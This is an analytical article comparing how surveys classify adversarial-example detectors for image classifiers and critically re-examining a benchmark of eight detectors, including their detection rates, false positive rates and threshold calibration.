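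Whether a method counts as a detector or an input transformation depends on how its output is used. Liang and colleagues proposed adaptive noise reduction, which smooths an image and reduces its range of values. Serban and colleagues list it as an input transformation, while Aldahdooh and colleagues list it as a detector, next to feature squeezing, because it flags an image if smoothing changes the predicted class. Both classifications are reasonable, since a system could use the smoothed image to correct the prediction or to test it.

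Detectors that need a specially trained classifier, such as reverse cross-entropy and Li and Shoukry's KoALA, fit this scheme badly. Both reject inputs as a guard does, but an engineer can't simply attach them to a finished model.

### Groups based on technique

Unlike the broader schemes, a scheme based on technique distinguishes between types of detectors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes three groups. Auxiliary model detectors train a separate network, or add a class to the existing one, to recognize adversarial examples. Statistical detectors look for properties whose distribution differs between clean and adversarial images. Prediction consistency detectors change the input or the network's parameters and check whether the prediction stays the same.

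Knowing a detector's technique helps readers guess which attacks it will miss, but isn't enough to tell them whether its results are comparable with another detector's. For example, a statistical method from Grosse and colleagues uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It judges a group of inputs together, so its success rate is not a detection rate for single images.

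The groups also overlap. Feinman and colleagues' dropout uncertainty method changes the network, calculates a statistic from the resulting predictions and passes the statistic to a trained logistic regression. The 2019 survey puts the method under prediction consistency, but it arguably fits any of the three groups.

### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

The most important distinction for interpreting a detection rate is whether the detector was trained on adversarial examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues call detectors supervised if they were, and unsupervised if they were trained only on clean data. They trace this distinction to two earlier reviews, *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) and *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019).

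Bulusu and colleagues classify detectors as supervised, semi-supervised or unsupervised, based on which labels are available for the anomalies in the training data. Their survey covers unintentional anomalies as well as deliberate attacks. In anomaly detection, "semi-supervised" commonly means that the system learns from examples known to be normal. Feature squeezing sets its threshold on clean images, so it would probably be semi-supervised in this sense, but Aldahdooh and colleagues call it unsupervised.

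Aldahdooh and colleagues say that supervised detectors generally score better because they learn from labeled attacks, but that this advantage is largely limited to the attacks used in training. They recommend that researchers concentrate on unsupervised detectors. This makes sense if attackers can use attacks that the detector wasn't trained on.

The label "supervised" leaves out which attacks a detector trained on. In their own experiments, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained and tested two supervised detectors, KD+BU and LID, on one attack at a time. They trained a third, NSS, only on PGD and then tested it on many other attacks, which is a harder test.

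### Supervision and technique together

Aldahdooh and colleagues classify detectors first by supervision and then by technique. Their summary table has 34 entries, distributed as follows.

| Technique | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary model | 10 | 5 |
| Statistical | 6 | 2 |
| Network invariant | 5 | 1 |
| Denoiser | 0 | 2 |
| Feature squeezing | 0 | 2 |
| Object-based | 0 | 1 |
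| Total | 21 | 13 |

A "network invariant" detector looks for abnormal activation patterns inside the network. The only object-based detector, UnMask, checks whether an image contains the features expected of its predicted class. If an attacker makes the classifier label a bicycle as a bird, UnMask should find few of a bird's features.

The scheme is the most detailed one described here, and it takes training data into account, but the groups at its second level are not clearly separated. The auxiliary model group is broad enough to include NSS, which is built on pixel statistics, while the statistical group is mainly for methods that test whether an input lies within the training data's distribution. KD+BU appears in both groups, with its uncertainty measure under auxiliary models and its kernel density under statistics, although Feinman and colleagues combined the two in one detector.

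Even the first-level split between supervised and unsupervised detectors can be confusing. Aldahdooh and colleagues list LID as supervised and train it on adversarial examples in their experiments. In discussing the merits of unsupervised detectors, however, they cite LID and SFAD as examples of methods that model normal data. They also use LID to illustrate how much storage unsupervised detectors need.

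This looks like an understandable slip, because the logistic regression is the only part of LID that needs adversarial examples. A simpler version that applies a threshold to one layer's estimate could work without them. The same is true of the Mahalanobis detector.

The next table shows where three detectors fall in four of the schemes. Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers as input. PixelDefend uses a generative model, trained on clean images, to estimate how probable an image is and to alter improbable ones.

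| Detector | *Adversarial Examples* | *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* | Serban and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | Reactive: detection | Prediction consistency | Guard: detector | Supervised: auxiliary model |
| Metzen and colleagues | Reactive: detection | Auxiliary model | Guard: detector | Supervised: network invariant |
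| PixelDefend | Reactive: detection and reconstruction | Gradient masking | Guard: detector | Unsupervised: denoiser |

The surveys differ most on PixelDefend. The 2019 survey classifies it as gradient masking, which means hiding the gradients that attackers rely on, and not as a detector. Its explanation is that putting a generative network in front of the classifier makes the whole system extremely deep, so the gradients become tiny or erratic. This classification is based on why PixelDefend might resist attacks, whereas the other surveys classify it by what it does to an image.

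A survey's conclusion about "auxiliary models" or "denoisers" therefore can't be carried over to another survey without checking which detectors each one includes.

### Reviews since 2023 and data other than images

Newer reviews still categorize defenses. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers defenses in general, and the detectors it cites include feature squeezing and ADNet. ADNet (2022) is a neural network based on an attention mechanism and on steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. In October 2025, Li and Shoukry still cited the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in January 2022.

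Some recent detectors fit the older categories poorly. The functional attribution method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues counts as unsupervised in the two-level scheme because it needs only trusted images, but none of the six techniques describes it well. Prediction consistency is the closest, but the method tracks losses rather than changes in the prediction.

The attacker's limits have to be defined differently for data other than images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes attacks on text that replace letters, swap words or paraphrase sentences. An attack on speech recognition limits the loudness of the added sound in decibels. On graphs, such as networks of linked users, attackers add or remove connections, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a change too small to notice.

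*Adversarial Examples* describes attackers who modify the object structure of a PDF file to get past a malware classifier. Methods that alter pixels, such as bit-depth reduction, have no obvious equivalent for these files, although methods that use a network's activations could in principle work. The survey observed that most defenses were designed for computer vision and called for new ones in other areas.

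### Stars for reported detection rates

For a reader who wants to know which detector is better, the descriptive surveys offer little. They mostly explain each method and repeat results from the original papers. Aldahdooh and colleagues give these results a common format by converting reported detection rates into stars. Each detector gets a rating for every dataset listed:

| Stars | Average reported detection rate |
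|---|---|
| 5 | 90–100% |
| 4 | 80–89% |
| 3 | 70–79% |
| 2 | 50–69% |
| 1 | 0–49% |

The surveys report results in broad bands instead of comparing the actual numbers. They explain that a direct comparison would be unfair because the original papers used different victim classifiers, datasets and attacks. The bands avoid false precision, since a gap of two percentage points between papers means very little if one of them used a weaker attack.

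A weak attack can still raise a detector's average by much more than the ten points that separate most star ratings. The table lists the attacks beside the stars, but readers have to adjust for attack strength themselves. The stars also leave out the false positive rate, so a detector could receive five stars while rejecting many clean images.

In the star table, for example, Gong and colleagues' detector, a separate binary classifier trained on clean and adversarial images, has five stars on CIFAR-10, where the listed attacks are FGSM and BIM. Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack and found that two detectors, this one and Grosse and colleagues', raised far too many false alarms on CIFAR-10. The table includes a warning about this weakness for Grosse's detector but not for Gong's.

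The table marks Gong's detector as "circumventable", meaning that researchers have found a way around it. Eleven of the 34 entries carry this mark, and eight of those cite Carlini and Wagner, who studied detectors from seven early papers. A later detector without the mark may be stronger, or researchers may not have seriously tried to get around it.

### Separate ratings for strength and testing

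Serban and colleagues also use stars, from one to three, but give each defense four separate ratings.

| Rating | One star | Three stars |
|---|---|---|
| Defense strength | Researchers have broken the defense | It holds against strong attacks |
| Complexity | Easy to deploy | Requires changing the model completely |
| Experimental setup | No threat model and undemanding tests | A correct threat model and demanding tests |
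| Research impact | Few citations per month | Many citations per month |

The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Three stars for complexity mean that a defense is hard to adopt, so more stars are not always better. Research impact measures attention, and Serban and colleagues acknowledge that citations don't directly indicate quality.

All twelve detectors in their table have one star for strength, which by the rating's definition means that each has been broken. All seven input transformations also have one star, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and five of the seven certified defenses, which come with formal proofs, have three. According to the more cautious accompanying text, *many* detectors fail against strong, adaptive attacks. The rating supports a general warning about detectors, but it can't be used to rank them because they all have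 the same number of stars.

The ratings for experimental setup vary more. MagNet, PixelDefend, and the detector by Metzen and colleagues get three stars, five detectors get two, and four get one. Rating the setup separately has an advantage over a single score because it shows that researchers can test a detector carefully by the standards of their time and others can still break it later.

The two star systems measure different things, so their ratings of the same detector can differ widely. Aldahdooh and colleagues give MagNet five stars on MNIST, based on how many adversarial examples it caught in its designers' tests. Serban and colleagues give it one star for strength because someone later defeated it.

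### Did Carlini and Wagner compare detectors?

Aldahdooh and colleagues present their work as the first experimental study of state-of-the-art detectors across white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks. They say that Carlini and Wagner's experiments showed how to break ten detectors but did not compare the detectors' performance.

Carlini and Wagner's abstract says that they "survey ten recent proposals" for detection "and compare their efficacy". They tested the detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same basic attack and attackers with three levels of knowledge. They also measured the L2 distance between an original image and the nearest adversarial example that gets past the defense. A detector adds some robustness if it forces attackers to make larger changes.

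That does compare the detectors, but it doesn't include a table of detection and false positive rates for every detector against every attack. Such a table would be less informative when an attacker can adapt to each detector, because nearly all the detection rates could be close to zero. The distance measure still shows whether one detector is harder to evade than another.

The claim to be first also needs some qualification, because designers of detectors often test rivals alongside their own. For example, Aldahdooh and colleagues cite results for LID and feature squeezing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from the paper that introduced NIC. Such tests share a setup, but the people running them have an interest in the outcome. So do Aldahdooh and colleagues, who designed SFAD, one of the eight detectors they compare. Their work is more distinctive for the breadth of its tests,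 which cover four datasets and attackers with and without access to the victim classifier, and for releasing the code so that others can rerun them.

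## What happened when eight detectors were run in one test environment?

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors against the same attacks on the same victim classifiers, and no detector performed best throughout. Their ranking changed with the dataset and the attack method. Feature squeezing caught 94.61% of white-box attacks on MNIST but only 43.9% on CIFAR-10. NIC had the highest white-box average on all four datasets but fell far behind SFAD and LID against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

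### The classifiers, the attacks and the count

Three of the eight detectors are supervised (KD+BU, LID and NSS) and five are unsupervised (feature squeezing, MagNet, DNR, SFAD and NIC). They are old, but researchers still use some of them as baselines. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, compares its method with feature squeezing and MagNet.

There was one victim classifier for each dataset. The benchmark's website, *detectors review*, gives their accuracy on clean images.

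| Dataset | Images | Victim classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 98.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Color photographs, ten classes | Slightly deeper convolutional network | 89.11% |
| SVHN | Photographs of house numbers | Small convolutional network | 94.98% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Shrunken photographs, 200 classes | DenseNet201, a very deep standard network | 64.48% |

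All the attacks were untargeted and came from one software library. The white-box attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD (L1, L2 and L∞), CW, a high-confidence variant of CW, DeepFool and JSMA. Most of these ran at several perturbation budgets, for a total of 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and 19 on MNIST. The black-box attacks were Square Attack, HopSkipJump, a pixel attack that alters a few pixels, and a spatial attack that rotates and shifts the image. For the gray-box tests, the experimenters ran most of the white-box algorithms on substitute networks and tested the resulting images on the victim network. The attacker was always a zero-knowledge adversary.

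The detection rates exclude failed attacks, so the number of images behind each rate varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, L∞ PGD with a budget of 8 (on the scale from 0 to 255) cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.11% to 0.78%, so nearly every test image produced an adversarial example. On MNIST, the classifier was still 76.97% accurate under FGSM with a budget of 32, so the detection rates for that attack use less than a quarter of the images.

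### White-box results

The averages below give every attack setting the same weight.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 52.97% | 46.32% | 48.74% | 30.58% |
| LID | 76.10% | 67.06% | 58.54% | 45.88% |
| NSS | 77.21% | 47.93% | 54.23% | 44.80% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.61% | 43.90% | 35.07% | 28.55% |
| MagNet | 78.69% | 10.11% | 40.40% | 1.19% |
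| DNR | 67.20% | 27.15% | 34.46% | not tested |
| SFAD | 90.02% | 51.69% | 49.76% | 35.46% |
| NIC | 99.84% | 78.65% | 85.67% | 100% |

Every detector did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and some did much worse. Aldahdooh and colleagues suspect that noisy images and needlessly complex classifiers are the cause. They also found that the parts of an image that influence the prediction mostly coincide with the digit on MNIST but extend into the texture around the object on CIFAR-10, which gives a small perturbation more places to affect the prediction.

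A simpler cause is that the attacks on MNIST were larger. The budgets for FGSM ran from 32 to 80 on MNIST and from 8 to 32 on CIFAR-10. MagNet caught 100% of the FGSM images at a budget of 32 on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it caught less than 4% under 15 of the 18 settings. The smaller perturbations, which an autoencoder's own errors can hide, probably explain a good deal of its poor performance on CIFAR-10, along with the harder images. The first two columns of the table therefore differ in attack size as well as dataset.

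The choice of attacks also affects the order within a column. Ten of the 18 settings on CIFAR-10 are versions of BIM or PGD, and SFAD is weak against both, averaging about 32% and 33%. It caught 87.68% of CW images, 89.57% of DeepFool and 95.02% of JSMA, but each of those attacks enters the average only once. If each of the seven algorithms had the same weight (counting high-confidence CW separately), NIC would average 74.3%, LID 70.5% and SFAD 66.1%, and NIC's lead over SFAD would shrink from 27 points to eight. Nobody knows how often real attackers would choose each algorithm, so both ways of averaging are reasonable, but a gap that depends so much on the weighting is little help in choosing which detector to install.

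Xu and colleagues reported that feature squeezing detected 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. In the new test, its average detection rate was about half that, at almost the same false positive rate of 5%. Aldahdooh and colleagues call their results consistent with the original paper's, which is true of the pattern, with strong results on digits and weaker ones on color photographs, but not of the detection rates. The two tests used different attacks and different classifiers, and in the new test feature squeezing caught only 8.2% and 0.2% of images from the two L∞ PGD settings.

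### Does the attacker's access change the order?

On CIFAR-10 it seems to.

| Detector | White-box | Black-box | Gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 46.32% | 33.53% | 26.01% |
| LID | 67.06% | 88.80% | 30.37% |
| NSS | 47.93% | 22.80% | 46.80% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.90% | 47.91% | 44.53% |
| MagNet | 10.11% | 24.46% | 13.82% |
| DNR | 27.15% | 45.52% | 29.33% |
| SFAD | 51.69% | 93.04% | 65.54% |
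| NIC | 78.65% | 58.16% | not tested |

NIC leads on white-box attacks, but SFAD and LID are far ahead of it on black-box ones. The black-box tests use different algorithms from the white-box tests, so these results don't quite show that SFAD is the detector to use against an attacker who can't see inside the classifier. The black-box tests leave out BIM and PGD, the attacks that lower SFAD's white-box average. SFAD detected between 89.76% and 95.57% of images from the four black-box attacks, about the same as for CW, DeepFool and JSMA when the attacker had full access to the classifier. The kind of perturbation may matter much more here than what the attacker could see.

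The spatial attack further complicates the comparison because it rotates CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them, so the perturbation is not small in any of the usual norms. NIC detected 48.77% of these images and LID detected 94.23%. Designers who worry only about small pixel changes could leave out that row, but NIC would still trail SFAD and LID on the other three.

MagNet's black-box average comes almost entirely from one attack. It caught 94.04% of the Square Attack images but less than 3% of the images from each of the other black-box attacks. Square Attack had a budget of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is again the size at which MagNet works.

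The black-box ranking is different again on the other datasets. On SVHN, SFAD has the highest average at 95.12%, followed by NIC at 79.80% and KD+BU at 77.11%, up from KD+BU's white-box average of 48.74%. On MNIST, NIC (99.85%) and SFAD (99.09%) are nearly equal. On Tiny-ImageNet, SFAD averages 73.88%, well above every other detector except NIC, which scored 100% there too.

### What happened under transfer

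The gray-box tests isolate the effect of access better, since the attack algorithms stay almost the same and only the network that supplies the gradients changes. They omit JSMA, and on Tiny-ImageNet also DeepFool, but this hardly alters the CIFAR-10 averages. In these tests, the detection rates of two of the supervised detectors dropped sharply. The following rates are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Detector | White-box | Gray-box |
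|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8 | LID | 94.39% | 2.78% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8 | KD+BU | 92.27% | 1.87% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8 | NSS | 57.06% | 51.41% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8 | SFAD | 29.49% | 26.47% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8 | Feature squeezing | 8.20% | 46.35% |
| DeepFool | LID | 63.57% | 88.39% |
| DeepFool | KD+BU | 54.02% | 83.74% |

LID went from catching almost all PGD images to catching almost none, even though the attack algorithm and budget were the same. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute a similar drop in KD+BU to transferred images having high density and low uncertainty, as clean images do. Transferred images aren't harder to detect in general, though, because feature squeezing did far better on them.

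A more likely explanation is that LID and KD+BU were trained on one kind of adversarial image and tested on another. Each fits a logistic regression to examples of one attack. The gray-box tables refer back to the white-box tables for false positive rates, which implies that the experimenters reused the detectors they had trained on white-box images. With full access, PGD pushes an image so deep into the wrong class that squeezing rarely changes the prediction. A transferred image fools the victim model only by accident and may lie much closer to the boundary. If so, the regression learned to recognize deeply misclassified images and was tested on images just past the boundary. This would also fit the DeepFool rows, where detection rates rose under transfer, because DeepFool stops at the boundary even with full access.

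NSS's results stayed steady because it measures the texture of the pixels and doesn't use the classifier. PGD leaves much the same texture whichever network is used to generate the attack.

Feature squeezing's average detection rate was 43.90% against white-box attacks and 44.53% against gray-box attacks. The experimenters expected little change from an unsupervised detector and attributed the small difference to how they calculated the threshold. But the average is stable partly because changes for individual attacks offset each other. From the white-box to the gray-box scenario, the rate rose from 8.74% to 54.16% for BIM with a budget of 8 and fell from 56.18% to 29.61% for CW. These changes are too large to come from a slightly different threshold.

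### Training, storage and delay

Aldahdooh and colleagues also rate the eight detectors on training effort, added storage, and how much they slow down each prediction, none of which a detection rate measures.

| Detector | Training | Storage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | High | Low | Low |
| LID | High | Low | Low |
| NSS | Middle | Low | Low |
| Feature squeezing | Low | Low | Middle |
| MagNet | Middle | Middle | Middle |
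| DNR | High | High | Low |
| SFAD | Middle | High | Low |
| NIC | High | High | High |

NIC, the detector with the best white-box rates, is the only one with the worst rating on all three. It trains and stores classifiers for every layer and must combine all their outputs before it produces a result. Feature squeezing trains nothing, but the victim classifier has to process the squeezed copies. DNR and SFAD store several extra classifiers, but these can run in parallel with the victim classifier, so they add little delay.

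The storage and delay ratings are estimates in three grades, not measurements in megabytes or seconds, and a few are hard to accept. KD+BU gets the lowest rating for both, although in Feinman and colleagues' design it runs the network 50 times on every input and needs stored training images. LID gets the same ratings, although it needs the activations of clean images for comparison. An engineer with a limit on memory or response time would have to measure storage and delay directly.

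The experimenters left DNR out of the Tiny-ImageNet tests because training its support vector machines would have been too computationally complex. They left NIC out of all the gray-box tests for a similar reason.

### Larger images

The experiment stops at Tiny-ImageNet. For ImageNet itself, whose photographs are usually cropped or scaled to at least 224 × 224 pixels, the review collects results from other papers, and most of them are discouraging:

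- LID detected 82% of attacks on average in the tests by NIC's designers, with a false positive rate of about 14.5%.
- Feature squeezing detected 43% of FGSM and 64% of BIM images in the same tests.
- NSS reached 84% in its own designers' tests, with limited success against CW.
- NIC did well in its own designers' tests, but it wrongly flagged 14.6% of clean images on ResNet50, a widely used network, and added 28% to the running time.
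- MagNet scaled badly and raised many false alarms, according to a paper on a rival denoiser.

The review mostly predicts how DNR and SFAD would perform. It expects SFAD to do well, especially against black-box attacks, CW and DeepFool. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021), which introduced SFAD, had already reported a small test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a 2017 competition. SFAD handled between 62% and 68% of PGD images correctly, depending on the budget, and 79.29% of DeepFool images. Those figures include pictures that the detector let through and the classifier still labeled correctly, so they aren't pure detection rates.

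### How common was the common protocol?

The detectors faced the same victims and the same attack algorithms. They did not get the same preparation.

| Detector | What it learned from | Departure from a uniform test |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU, LID | Clean images and the attack under test | A separate detector for each attack |
| NSS | Clean images and PGD | Most test attacks were new to it |
| Feature squeezing | Clean images, for the threshold | None of note |
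| MagNet | Clean images | Tested without its repair step |
| DNR | Clean images | No Tiny-ImageNet test |
| SFAD | Clean images | Designed by three of the experimenters |
| NIC | Clean images | Parameters not tuned, no gray-box tests |

The detectors also ran at different false positive rates. The average for NSS alone went from 0% on MNIST to about 22% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The first row is the most serious departure. LID scores 88.8% on black-box attacks after training on examples of each one, while SFAD scores 93.04% without having seen any of them. Comparing the two scores directly therefore overrates LID. In practice, a defender would have to guess the attack beforehand to train LID this way, and the transfer results give an idea of how badly a wrong guess can turn out.

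Training on each attack separately didn't always help. On Tiny-ImageNet, KD+BU's detection rate and false positive rate are both 0% in seven of the 17 white-box settings, evidently because the logistic regression had learned to classify every image as clean. Without these seven settings, KD+BU's average detection rate would be 52% instead of 30.58%. The experimenters partly blamed the bandwidth of the density measure, which did not suit the dataset. Something similar seems to have happened on CIFAR-10, where KD+BU caught 36.99% of L2 PGD images at a budget of 0.25, 0.12% at 0.3125 and 55.01% at 0.5. It is hard to think of a property of the images that would make detection fail only at the middle budget. Some of the low rates for KD+BU and LID are therefore the result of a failed fit, and are little evidence of whether density or dimensionality carries a useful signal.

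NSS had a harder task than the other two supervised detectors because its designers had trained it on only 1,000 PGD images. Its detection rates on PGD may still be inflated. Aldahdooh and colleagues write that they used the "whole testing data of successful attacks", which, taken literally, would mean that they tested NSS on images it had been trained on. Any overlap can't have helped much on CIFAR-10, where NSS detected only 57.06% of L∞ PGD images with a budget of 8.

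MagNet's results measure only its detector and leave out its repair step. The experimenters point out that this is why their results disagree with those of MagNet's designers. The comparison is fair to MagNet's detector, but it doesn't show how well the full defense works.

NIC's results on Tiny-ImageNet look too good. It detected 100% of adversarial images there for all 17 white-box settings and all four black-box attacks. No other detector averaged 50% on the white-box ones, and on CIFAR-10 NIC itself caught only 43.64% of FGSM images at a budget of 8. It wasn't just flagging everything, because it accepted about 90% of clean images. The discussion of its results offers no explanation. Perhaps DenseNet201, which is much deeper than the other victim models, gives NIC many more layers in which to detect anomalies. But 21 perfect scores with no tuning would also be expected if the attacked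 images had gone through a processing step that the clean ones had not, such as a different rescaling or rounding. Running NIC on clean images processed in the same way as the attacked ones would show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the Tiny-ImageNet results are weak evidence for NIC, and its results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN are better support for ranking it first.

### The experimenters' own detectors

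The experimenters are connected to NSS as well as SFAD, though the link to NSS is less obvious. *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics* (Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues, 2020) introduced NSS, and three of the paper's four authors also wrote the review. All four of the review's authors had therefore helped design at least one of the eight detectors.

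There is no sign that Aldahdooh and colleagues skewed the review's results. SFAD, their own detector, comes third or fourth in the white-box averages on every dataset, and NSS looks mediocre in most of the tables. But SFAD did have an advantage, because in their SFAD paper they had chosen its settings separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architectures and accuracies (98.73% and 89.11%) as those in the review. NIC ran with parameters that nobody had optimized, and KD+BU with a bandwidth that was wrong at least on Tiny-ImageNet.

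SFAD's results in the review are therefore closer to a rerun than to a new test. For CW on CIFAR-10, the SFAD paper reports a "total accuracy" of 90.02%, of which 20.09 points are images that passed the detector and were labeled correctly. Counting only successful attacks gives a detection rate of about 87.4%, compared with 87.68% in the review. The same calculation for DeepFool gives 89.3%, compared with 89.57%. The close match suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how SFAD would perform on a classifier its designers had never worked with. The results on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet only partly answer that question, because the same people set up SFAD there too.

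Others could fill this gap, since outsiders are invited to add detectors, attacks and victim classifiers to *detectors review*. Contributors would do well to check the attack list first, because the site gives settings for ZOO, a black-box attack, while the review reports results for a different one, the pixel attack.

### The conclusions against the tables

Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that most detectors are not robust against new or unknown attacks, and that no robust detector exists yet. The first conclusion follows from the tables, where no detector averaged 80% against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, even though the attackers weren't trying to evade it. The second relies on earlier work by others who deliberately attacked detectors, as Aldahdooh and colleagues acknowledge.

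Some of the review's remarks on individual detectors are too generous. It says that SFAD performs best overall on MNIST, but NIC and feature squeezing both beat it on white-box attacks, NIC narrowly beats it on black-box attacks, and feature squeezing beats it under transfer. It also calls NIC, like SFAD, effective against black-box attacks, but on CIFAR-10 NIC caught between 48.77% and 67.53% of them. Finally, it predicts that NIC's gray-box results would be comparable to its white-box results. This is only a guess, because the rates for single attacks shifted considerably even for other detectors that train only on clean images.

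The results cast doubt on the review's claim that supervised detectors generally perform better, at least on attacks they know. Against white-box attacks, supervised detectors averaged higher than unsupervised ones on CIFAR-10 (53.8% to 42.3%) and SVHN (53.8% to 49.1%), but much lower on MNIST (68.8% to 86.1%). The best single detector was unsupervised on every dataset, even though the supervised detectors KD+BU and LID had the advantage of training on the test attack.

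The recommendation to concentrate on unsupervised detectors has better support. Between the white-box and gray-box tests on CIFAR-10, the supervised detectors' average fell from 53.8% to 34.4%. The average of the four unsupervised detectors that took both tests rose from 33.2% to 38.3%, though SFAD accounts for most of that rise. NSS, the one supervised detector whose signal doesn't depend on the victim classifier, lost only about one point. So what a detector measures may matter as much for transfer as whether it was trained on adversarial examples. The two effects are hard to separate with only three supervised detectors in the experiment.

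## How do thresholds and metrics change which detector looks best?

Changing the threshold or metric can reverse the ranking of two detectors even if the scores they assign to inputs stay the same. This could affect the CIFAR-10 white-box results of Aldahdooh and colleagues, because the eight detectors ran at false positive rates from 0.77% to 10.9%.

### Detection rates next to false positive rates

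| Detector | Detection rate | FPR | Detection rate minus FPR | Detection rate divided by FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 78.65% | 10.08% | 68.57 | 7.8 |
| LID | 67.06% | 9.99% | 57.07 | 6.7 |
| SFAD | 51.69% | 10.90% | 40.79 | 4.7 |
| NSS | 47.93% | 6.56% | 41.37 | 7.3 |
| KD+BU | 46.32% | 3.94% | 42.38 | 11.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 43.90% | 5.07% | 38.83 | 8.7 |
| DNR | 27.15% | 10.01% | 17.14 | 2.7 |
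| MagNet | 10.11% | 0.77% | 9.34 | 13.1 |

By detection rate, SFAD is third and KD+BU fifth. After subtraction of the FPR they change places, and NSS stays between them.

The subtraction accounts for attacks that a detector catches by chance. A detector that flagged 10.9% of all images at random would catch about 10.9% of the adversarial ones. SFAD detected 10.95% of L2 PGD images with a budget of 0.5, which is no better than random flagging at that rate. MagNet's detection rate was below its own FPR in 14 of the 18 attack settings.

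Still, subtraction is only a rough correction. It gives one more false alarm per hundred clean images the same weight as one more missed attack per hundred adversarial ones, which would suit few applications. Dividing instead is no less reasonable, and it ranks MagNet first, although MagNet misses nine attacks in ten. SFAD, NSS and KD+BU are also within 1.6 points of one another after subtraction, which is too close to rank them.

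A bigger limitation is that each row describes a single threshold. If SFAD were adjusted to flag only 3.94% of clean images, its detection rate would fall too, but the table doesn't show how far. Full ROC curves would show both detection rates at the same FPR. If one curve lay above the other throughout, that detector would be the better choice for every defender, but if the curves crossed, the choice would depend on how many false alarms the defender could tolerate.

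The experimenters trained KD+BU and LID separately on each attack, so even the single row is an average over 18 detectors. LID's false positive rate ranged from 0% to 24.71%. Against L1 PGD with a budget of 10, LID caught 48.18% of the adversarial images while rejecting almost a quarter of the clean ones.

### How experimenters set a threshold, and why it misses

Most unsupervised detectors start from a target. The experimenter decides what FPR is acceptable, scores a set of clean images, and places the threshold so that only that share of them would raise an alarm. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, describe this procedure for their reconstruction error, where the threshold should be as low as the target allows. (Their text asks for the highest threshold that keeps false positives under the limit, but this must be a slip, since a high enough threshold would flag nothing.)

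Aldahdooh and colleagues used such targets for four detectors. For NIC, they set ν, a parameter of its one-class classifiers, to 0.1, which allows roughly 10% of the training data to fall outside the boundary. KD+BU, LID and NSS had no target, so the trained classifier's decision boundary determined their FPR.

| Detector | Target FPR | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
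| Feature squeezing | 5% | 5.27% | 5.07% | 5.10% | 5.33% |
| MagNet | 1% on MNIST, 5% elsewhere | 0.20% | 0.77% | 0.49% | 0.90% |
| DNR | 10% | 10.01% | 10.01% | 10.00% | not tested |
| SFAD | 10% | 10.79% | 10.90% | 11.02% | 16.38% |
| NIC | about 10% | 10.12% | 10.08% | 9.99% | 10.09% |

Small misses are to be expected, because the calibration images are only a sample. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a rule that allows for this. To get an FPR of α from n clean scores, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

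k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, this is the 4,751st score. The rule keeps the FPR at or below the target on average over possible calibration sets, provided that future clean images come from the same source. It also gives the smallest usable calibration set. With fewer than 99 clean images, k is larger than n for a target of 1%, so no score in the set is high enough. A target of 0.1% takes at least 999.

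Yun and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, and measured an FPR of 5.58%. Sampling error in the two sets has a combined standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so it could easily account for the difference from the target rate.

MagNet also had 5,000 calibration images, yet its FPR on CIFAR-10 was 0.77% instead of 5%, a gap far too large to be chance. The usual explanations would make the FPR too high, not too low. If the autoencoders had already seen the calibration images, they would have rebuilt them unusually well, and the resulting threshold would have been too low and raised too many alarms. MagNet also flags an image if any of its detectors does, so two detectors with an FPR of 5% each would have a combined FPR between 5% and 10%. The review doesn't explain the gap. MagNet allowed far fewer false alarms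 than feature squeezing, which had the same target, and this may be why it missed some attacks.

SFAD, by contrast, exceeded its target. Its agreement test has no threshold to calibrate, and disagreement is probably common on Tiny-ImageNet, where the victim classifier is right only about 65% of the time. This test may therefore account for much of the excess.

DNR's near-perfect 10.01% is less impressive than it seems, because the experimenters calculated its threshold from clean test images. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does something similar with detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. It sets a threshold for an FPR of 1% on the same harmless inputs that it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors, because anyone deploying one has to choose the threshold in advance.

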